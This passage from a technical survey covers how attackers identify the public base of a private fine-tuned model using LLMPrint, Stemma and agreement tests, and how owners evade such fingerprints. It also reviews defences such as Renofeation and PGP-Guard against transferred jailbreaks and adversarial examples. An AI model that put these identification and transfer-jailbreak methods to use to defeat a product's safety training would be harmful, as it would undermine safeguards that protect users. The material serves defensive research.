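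where $\mu_c$ is the control's agreement and $\bar\mu$ the average of the two rates. With only 100 words the same gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If the tester already knew from a great deal of other data that unrelated models agree exactly 40 percent of the time, only the 60 percent would be uncertain, and the gaps would be about 13 and 4 standard errors.

A gap of 2.8 standard errors or more would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. That is convincing if the attacker had one candidate in mind from the start. An attacker who has no idea which base model was used will try many, and each attempt is another chance of a false match. If an attacker tested 57 wrong candidates, each with an independent 5 percent risk of a false match, at least one would falsely match about 95 percent of the time.

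The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For 57 tests, each candidate would have to pass at 0.05/57, or about 0.09 percent, which requires a gap of about 3.1 standard errors. The result from 1,000 words passes easily, but the result from 100 words fails.

Nikolić and colleagues use a less strict variant, the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the comparisons from clearest to least clear. With $m$ comparisons, the clearest must pass at $0.05/m$, the next at $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until the last must pass at 0.05. Their tester first finds which of the candidates and controls agrees with the suspect most often, instead of testing each candidate separately. If that model is a control, the tester reports no match. If it is a candidate, the tester compares it with all the other models and names it as the base only if it beats every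 one.

#### How often the test is right

The researchers tried this test on two collections of public models. One had 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 derivatives of them. The other had 57 pretrained models with under a billion weights, 383 derivatives, and 148 models with no known relation to any other. *Precision* is the share of the test's reported matches that are correct, and *recall* is the share of derivatives whose base the test finds.

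| Sentences per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 sentences, recall on the smaller models reached 82 percent. Precision fell as the number of sentences rose, because with a larger sample testers also detect slight similarities between models with no common ancestor. When the tester suspected one particular base, precision was close to 100 percent. But the wrong suspects in that experiment were random models, so the result is weak evidence that a tester could tell a base from its closest sibling.

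With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 percent on the larger models and below 10 percent on the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. The controls for a coding model should include other coding models, or the ordinary similarity between any two such models will look like evidence that one was built on the other.

An attacker can download the candidate bases and query them without limit, so only the number of queries to the product matters. At the limit of 100 queries a day assumed earlier for a hosted service, 3,000 sentences would take a month. By choosing sentences on which the candidates disagree, the researchers reduced this to 500 sentences, or five days, without losing accuracy.

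A bigger obstacle is that most commercial products are chat models. A chat service wraps each message in a template that marks it as the user's turn, and may comment on an unfinished sentence instead of completing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated the test on 56 public models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It reports the AUC, the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each received its usual format. Part of the fall came from comparing pretrained models in plain text with derivatives in chat format, but the AUC was still only 0.722 when the candidate was a chat model too. The retest scored each pair by agreement alone, and comparing the scores against controls might have recovered some of the loss.

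### Fingerprints made from the candidate base

A tester can look for questions that the candidate base model answers in unusual ways, rather than asking random ones. A set of these questions and their answers is called a *fingerprint*.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; a different Hu group from the one that attacked models built on CLIP) describes a method called LLMPrint. For each question, the method selects two words of the same kind, such as two animals, and prompts the base model for a random word. It then uses GCG, the search method behind the standard text jailbreak, to find a string that makes the base model choose between those two words with a slight preference for one. An unrelated model is unlikely to share such a slight preference, and making every other word improbable helps the preference survive fine-tuning.

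The fingerprint has 300 such questions, and the tester counts how many of the base's preferences the suspect shares. The suspect counts as a match if its total is well above the average for 13 unrelated models. Making the fingerprint requires the base's weights and about 60 hours on one GPU for a model with 8 billion weights. Checking the suspect takes 300 queries if the service returns word probabilities. If it returns only text, the tester asks each question 100 times to see which word comes up more often. That takes 30,000 queries, or 300 days at 100 a day.

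The table shows the share of true derivatives that the method detected.

| Base model | Fine-tuned, text only | Quantized, text only | Fine-tuned, with probabilities | Quantized, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% | 83.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.3% | 98.4% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% | 81.2% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 96.1% | 88.9% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
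| SmolLM2 135M | 86.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |

The method wrongly matched at most 1.5 percent of unrelated models. Some of the quantized groups were small (24 models for Llama and 10 for SmolLM2), so their rates are rough. The method also recognised 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama 3 with other models.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the misses to derivatives that fine-tuning or quantization had damaged. This explanation fits Mistral, whose missed fine-tuned derivatives scored about 20 points lower than the base on the worst of three general ability tests. It fits DeepSeek less well, because the drop there was under 6 points.

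The paper also tests whether an owner can hide the base model. An owner who knew the exact questions and word pairs fine-tuned the model to reverse its preferences, and the detection rate fell to zero. An owner who knew the method and the fixed wording of the request, but not the word pairs, trained against a substitute fingerprint, which reduced detection to 16.7 percent. An owner who had only a general idea of the method and used different wording reduced it only to 96.7 percent. The paper calls the method strongly robust, but its wording and code are now public, so the 16.7 percent result is relevant to anyone who uses it as published. A tester who privately changes the wording should do better.

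Zhang and colleagues got much worse results from LLMPrint, with an AUC of 0.516 in normal formats and 0.625 with plain text throughout. To save computing time, they used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and a fifth as many search steps, which may have weakened it. But in the inventors' test on Llama, the same cut in steps still gave a detection rate of 91.1 percent, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

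#### Shared mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, takes its name from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copy came from which by the variants they share. The tester looks for multiple-choice exam questions that the base model consistently answers with the same wrong option, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model seldom answers that way. Two models that know the subject will both choose the right answer, so a shared, unusual mistake is stronger evidence of descent than a shared right answer.

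A fingerprint consists of 40 questions, each asked with the options in four different orders, so checking a suspect model takes 160 queries. Finding a question format that the model answers reliably can take up to about 600 more. At 100 queries a day, the whole check takes up to roughly eight days. The tester needs the base model's word probabilities to choose the questions, but only text from the suspect model.

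Stemma's AUC was 0.967 across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With a threshold at which at most 1 percent of unrelated pairs were flagged as related, it detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs. The related models included fine-tuned, quantized, merged and distilled versions (ones trained on another model's answers), but the study gives no separate rate for each kind. The detection rate was 93.5 percent when the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only the product's system instructions, retrieved documents or randomness settings.

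In plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' simpler method had a slightly higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), but it detected fewer related pairs at the 1 percent threshold (81.6 percent against 89.8 percent). Stemma's main advantage is that a letter chosen from four options means the same thing in any format.

Nobody in the study tried to evade Stemma. Zhang and colleagues note that an owner could retrain the model on the public question collection used for the fingerprints, and suggest that testers use a mixture of collections or private questions. The method also needs a model that answers multiple-choice questions reliably, which rules out some weak ones. A product that refuses questions outside its subject would be awkward to test for the same reason.

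### How sure an attacker can be

These measurements do not establish that attackers can infer the base of a private model with over 90 percent accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues' 90 to 95 percent is precision, and their test also misses 10 to 20 percent of derivatives. The closest figure to identification accuracy in their study is that the true base agreed with the derivative more than any other model did 93 percent of the time with 10 possible bases and 89 percent with 57, always on plain text. LLMPrint exceeded 90 percent for all five bases only on fine-tuned models whose word probabilities were visible, and it tests only whether a model comes from one given base. Stemma's 0.967 is an AUC, not a share of correct answers.

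The 2025 paper *Independence Tests for Language Models* doesn't support the claim for private models either, because its tests compare two models' weights and internal activations, which the owner of a private derivative doesn't publish.

LLMPrint, Stemma and the test by Nikolić and colleagues also use only text. They could help show that a product came from Qwen2-VL's language model, for example, but would not identify an image encoder that the owner took from elsewhere. The attacks through CLIP require identifying that encoder.

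These limits matter more to a licence holder than to an attacker. A false accusation can cause legal and reputational harm, and Zhang and colleagues advise against acting on a test score without other evidence, such as development records. An attacker who picks the wrong base mostly loses the time spent building the failed attack, and can then try the next candidate. A test that usually ranks the right model near the top is therefore good enough for an attacker, even if its precision would be too low for a court.

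## Defences that separate a fine-tuned model from its public base

The defences in this section change the fine-tuned model itself so that an attack that works on the public base stops working on it. Making the base harder to identify or limiting how often customers can query the product does not help once an attacker has guessed the base and built an input that works the first time.

### Pushing the features away

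Wang and colleagues, whose 2018 attack made one person's photograph match another's features, also tested several defences. The most effective one retrains the derivative so that its features move away from the base's. Let $\phi_K$ be the base model up to layer $K$ and $\phi'_K$ the same part of the derivative. In simplified form, the owner lowers the classification loss subject to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi'_K(x_i)-\phi_K(x_i)\rVert_2 \ge D ,$$

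where the $x_i$ are training images and $D$ is a distance that the owner picks.

After this retraining, the attacker can still match the target's features in the public network, but the match no longer holds in the private one. The study reports that the defence stopped the attacks tested and obscured which public network the classifier came from. The second effect makes sense because the 2018 test for recognising a base works only if the owner left the features unchanged.

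Distance by itself does not guarantee protection, though. Suppose retraining merely added 10 to every feature. Bob's features would move a long way, from $(4,0)$ to $(14,10)$, but the new head could cancel the shift with a different constant. Any picture of Alice that matched Bob's features exactly in the public network would also match them in the private one. The owner needs pictures with similar features in the base to have different features in the derivative. Since the defence worked, training must have changed the features in a more useful way than a uniform shift. The owner can check this by running attack pictures through the derivative and measuring how far their features are from the target's.

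The owner also has to make the model's features differ from the public base's without losing accuracy, which is harder with little data. Even ordinary retraining of every layer made the 2018 face network much less accurate.

### Copying the base's features but not its weights

In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) looked for a way to keep the accuracy that a public base provides without keeping its weights. They used Rezaei and Liu's attack, which drives one feature of the public network to a very large value. They started the attack from real photographs and let it change each colour value by up to 40 percent of its range, compared with 3 to 6 percent in most of the image studies described earlier.

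The owner started from a small ImageNet network (ResNet-18) and trained classifiers for dog breeds, bird species, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. The table averages the reported results over these five tasks. Attack success is the share of correctly classified photographs that the attack made the classifier get wrong.

| How the owner trained the classifier | Starting weights | Accuracy | Attack success |
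|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | Public | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | Public | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| DELTA | Public | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| DELTA with adversarial training | Public | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| DELTA from random weights | Random | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Renofeation | Random | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| No use of the base at all | Random | 67.9% | 5.5% |

DELTA is an earlier fine-tuning method. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new network's features differ from the base's:

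$$\sum_{l}\lVert f_l(x,\theta)-f_l(x,\theta_0)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $\theta$ the new weights and $\theta_0$ the public ones. This gave the best accuracy of the methods that Chin and colleagues compared at first, and made the classifier more vulnerable than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Renofeation keeps the penalty but starts from random weights. To make the copying imprecise, it randomly switches off 10 percent of the features during training (dropout) and averages many snapshots of the weights at the end. The resulting classifiers were on average as accurate as ordinarily fine-tuned ones, and the attack worked on them about as rarely as on networks that had never used the base.

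In the row for DELTA from random weights, the network inherited none of the base's weights but still acquired part of the weakness. Matching the base's features was enough for the attack to succeed 60.8 percent of the time on human actions, though only 7.3 percent on birds. Dropout and averaging each increased the remaining difference from the base's features and reduced the attack's success on every task. Chin and colleagues also found, for the first five training methods they tried across all five tasks, that the attack succeeded less often the further a classifier's weights or features were from the base's.

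Renofeation was 6.3 points less accurate than DELTA on the dog task, probably because ImageNet already contains the same dog pictures and the public weights hold knowledge that a small training set can't restore. On the other four tasks, the two methods were equally accurate on average. With only a third of the training data, Renofeation fell 2.7 points behind DELTA on average over all five tasks, compared with 1.3 points with the full data. Training from random weights also took 90,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. That is practical for a small image classifier, but for a chat model it would mean repeating the pretraining that the owner used a public base to avoid.

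The attack in this test succeeded just 5.5 percent of the time on classifiers that had never used the base, so Renofeation only had to break the link between the fine-tuned model and its base. Attacks designed for transfer work much better between separately trained encoders, as in Pulfer and colleagues' tests, and Renofeation would probably not stop them.

*ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise that discards only part of the base. The method runs the public model on the owner's data and records which units respond. It then keeps the weights that matter for the owner's task and retrains the others from scratch, on the reasoning that weights the task never uses add nothing to accuracy but can still carry weaknesses. In tests on seven kinds of defect, four models and eight datasets, it reduced inherited defects by 63 to 86 percent for image tasks and by 40 to 61 percent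 for language tasks, and lowered accuracy by about 3 percent on average. By the same kind of measure, Renofeation reduced the attack's success by 88 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the two studies counted different defects.

### Starting from a robust encoder

An owner can also keep using a public encoder but choose one that its developer trained on adversarial examples. This approach doesn't depend on secrecy. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that explains what it can guarantee.

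Let $g(x)$ be the encoder's features and let the owner's head be a single linear layer, with a row of weights $W_j$ for each class $j$. The classifier's score for class $j$ is $f_j(x)=W_j\cdot g(x)$. If it currently answers $y$, then no perturbation $\delta$ within the budget can change the answer as long as

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}$$

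holds for every such $\delta$. The proof takes one step. The perturbation changes the gap between the two scores by $(W_y-W_j)\cdot(g(x+\delta)-g(x))$, which can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 2, and the two rows of weights differ by a vector of length 1.5. The features then have to move by at least $3/1.5=2$ before the answer can change. If the encoder never lets a permitted perturbation move them that far, the answer is safe, even from an attacker who has the whole derivative.

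A companion result limits the rise in the loss. For the usual classification loss, the average rise under attack is at most

$$2\,\max_j\lVert W_j\rVert_2\cdot S,\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

The number $S$, the *adversarial sensitivity*, doesn't involve the owner's labels or head. An owner can calculate it on unlabelled pictures before training anything.

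Both results set loose upper limits on the damage. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 with a new head for CIFAR-10, the second formula limits the rise in loss to 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. The first condition held for only 13.4 percent of the pictures, while the classifier got 42.2 percent right under attack. A classifier built on a fragile encoder is not necessarily fragile. The formulas cover only a linear head on a frozen encoder.

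Nern and colleagues tested two public encoders trained on adversarial examples, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They either froze the encoder or fine-tuned all of it, then attacked the resulting model directly. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and buildings.

| Encoder | Owner's task | Sensitivity $S$ | Frozen: accuracy / under attack | Fine-tuned: accuracy / under attack |
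|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

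Freezing the CIFAR-100 encoder preserves much of its robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Fine-tuning it recovers the accuracy but can destroy nearly all the robustness. The ImageNet encoder is robust on ImageNet, where its sensitivity is 1.27, and on the similar photographs of Intel Image. On enlarged pictures of clothes, its sensitivity was about forty times as high, and the frozen version had zero accuracy under attack. Fine-tuning helped in this case. The owner therefore can't rely on a developer's claim that an encoder is robust without testing the encoder on the kind of pictures the owner uses.

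These figures describe an attacker who has the fine-tuned model, so they are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker with only the base would achieve. The evidence on transferred attacks is mixed. A robustly pretrained base helped much more against Zheng and colleagues' attack than against Ban and Dong's. For CLIP, attacks built on the ordinary encoder almost never worked on models with adversarially retrained encoders. That result is less reassuring if the robust encoder is also public, because the attacker can download it and build attacks on it instead.

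### Secretly rewriting a chat model's weights

Tan and colleagues tested existing jailbreak defences against PGP, their attack on fine-tuned chat models, and then proposed their own, PGP-Guard. The table gives PGP's transfer success rates, averaged over the five derivatives of each base.

| Defence | What the owner does | Llama 2 7B | Average of eight bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6% | 75.9% |
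| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| In-context defence | Shows the model examples of refusals before each request | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Self-reminder | Adds an instruction to answer responsibly | 64.8% | 69.6% |
| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Intent-aware training | Adds 1,000 examples that label the intent of a request | 58.8% | 59.7% |
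| Circuit breaker | Trains LoRA matrices to disrupt harmful internal states | 54.6% | 58.6% |
| PGP-Guard | Secretly transforms the base before fine-tuning | 18.2% | 26.1% |

The perplexity filter had no effect because PGP produces fairly natural text, whose perplexity stayed under the filter's threshold. The other existing defences are general and don't use information about the model's origin. The best of them lowered the average by 17 points, compared with 50 for PGP-Guard.

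PGP-Guard rewrites the public weights so that the numbers change but the model's answers don't. It uses two operations. One reorders the hidden units in each of the model's fully connected blocks. If a block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a function applied to each unit separately, the owner picks a random reordering $P$ and uses

$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad b_1'=Pb_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^{\top}.$$

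One operation reorders the model's units, each of which keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The other rescales the attention blocks, where the model compares vectors called queries and keys. The owner multiplies each entry of the queries by a random number and divides the matching entry of the keys by the same number, so their products stay the same. A similar pair of changes applies to the vectors that attention passes on. The reorderings and scales form a secret key. The owner then fine-tunes the rewritten model as usual.

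The defence seems to have little effect on the model's performance. On Llama 2 7B, the loss on ordinary test data was nearly the same with and without it, and accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3 percent with it and 28.3 percent without. In one coding test, the share of answers that were valid Python fell from 83.1 to 80.0 percent, and in another, a similar measure fell from 100 to 96.1 percent. Both tests check only whether the code is well formed, not whether it solves the task.

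#### Guessing the key

An attacker who knows about the defence can pick a random key, apply it to the public base, and fine-tune the result to get a practice model. Tan and colleagues made ten such attempts for each of three base models, at about 12 GPU hours each, and recorded the best result on each derivative. These best results averaged 29.9 percent. For Llama 2 7B alone, the average was 23.3 percent, about five points above the 18.2 percent that the attack achieved without guessing a key.

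That gain may be due to chance. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 18 percent, chance moves a measured rate by about four points, and the best of ten independent measurements would typically be about six points too high. An attacker with no access to the derivative also couldn't tell which of the ten attempts had worked best.

### Why would rewriting the weights help?

The published tests show that PGP-Guard works against PGP, but not why. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the protected model having a different internal representation from the public one, which stops the attacker from exploiting the base's weaknesses directly. The argument below is an analysis of that explanation, not a published result.

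Before fine-tuning, the rewritten model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, so any jailbreak prompt that works on the public model also works on the rewritten one. PGP would succeed about 87 percent of the time, as it does on the public Llama 2 7B. The internal representation that PGP uses doesn't change either, because its probes read the vectors passed between layers, and the reordering and rescaling inside each block cancel out before the vectors leave it. All of the protection must therefore come from how the rewriting affects later training.

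Reordering hidden units can't have such an effect. If the owner swaps two units, their gradients swap too, so each training step changes the same weights by the same amounts in different positions. After any number of steps, the reordered model is the ordinary fine-tuned model with its units in another order, apart from rounding errors and random choices made during training.

Rescaling does change training. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, $ab$. Let $s$ be the learning rate times the slope of the loss with respect to that product. One step of gradient descent replaces $a$ by $a-sb$ and $b$ by $b-sa$, so the product changes by

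$$(a-sb)(b-sa)-ab=-s\,(a^2+b^2)+s^2ab .$$

When $s$ is small, the last term hardly matters. With $a=b=1$, the product falls by $2s$. Rescaling the weights to 2 and 0.5 keeps the product at 1, so the model's function is unchanged. But the same step now lowers the product by $4.25s$, so the model learns more than twice as fast.

A particular rescaling can also slow learning, for instance by turning 2 and 0.5 back into 1 and 1. But if a scale $c$ and its inverse are equally likely, the average change in the product is multiplied by $(c^2+1/c^2)/2$, which is at least 1. This factor is about 2.1 for $c=2$ and about 50 for $c=10$.

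The size of the effect depends on the training method. Adam, a common choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight so that all weights move by roughly the same amount. In the example, the first step would change the product by 2.5 units with rescaling and 2 without. This is a much smaller difference, though large scaling factors would still matter.

PGP-Guard may therefore protect the fine-tuned model by moving it further from the base during fine-tuning. If so, an owner might get the same protection from a higher learning rate or longer training, with no secret key. Renofeation's results fit this idea, since classifiers further from the base were harder to attack.

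Two of Tan and colleagues' results count against the idea that separating a fine-tuned model from its public base protects it. PGP's success on an unprotected Llama 2 7B derivative hardly depended on the learning rate or the length of training, although ordinary variations in training may be too small to test the idea.

The second result is harder to explain. Prompts built on Qwen worked on DeepSeek's ordinary Alpaca derivative more than 76 percent of the time, although the two models come from different companies and share no weights. Prompts built on DeepSeek itself worked on its protected derivatives only 31.2 percent of the time. If the defence only cut the link to the base, the protected derivatives should be about as vulnerable as an unrelated model. They may have become harder to jailbreak in general, or less able to write a coherent harmful answer, and the judge would also count an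 incoherent answer as a failed attack.

### An experiment that would settle it

Tan and colleagues tested the reordering and rescaling together, so the first step is to test them separately. The comparison below uses Llama 2 7B, with the same fine-tuning data in the same order each time.

| Model under attack | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, not fine-tuned | About 87% | The rewriting changed the model's answers |
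| Reordered only, then fine-tuned | About 70% | The analysis of reordering is wrong |
| Rescaled only, then fine-tuned | About 18% | The two operations only work together |
| Not rewritten, fine-tuned at a higher learning rate | About 18% if distance is what protects | Near 70%, rescaling does something that distance alone doesn't |

The check in the first row is worth making because Llama models encode word order by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys. Rescaling preserves the model's answers exactly only if both entries in a pair get the same scale. Separate random scales would slightly damage the model before training began.

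For the last row, the researchers would raise the learning rate until the model had moved as far from the base as the rescaled one. They could measure this by giving both models the same harmless prompts and comparing the probabilities they assign to the next word. They shouldn't compare weights, because reordering a model's weights can make it look far from one that behaves identically. They would also need to check that the two models are equally good at their ordinary tasks, since a high learning rate can ruin a model.

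Evaluations should also test each fine-tuned model against two more attacks, PGP built directly on it and PGP built on an unrelated base. If the direct attack still succeeds about 87 percent of the time on the protected model, the defence has separated the model from its base without making the model itself safer, and the owner has to keep the weights secret. If the direct attack fails too, the model has become more robust or less capable, and the key may not need to be secret.
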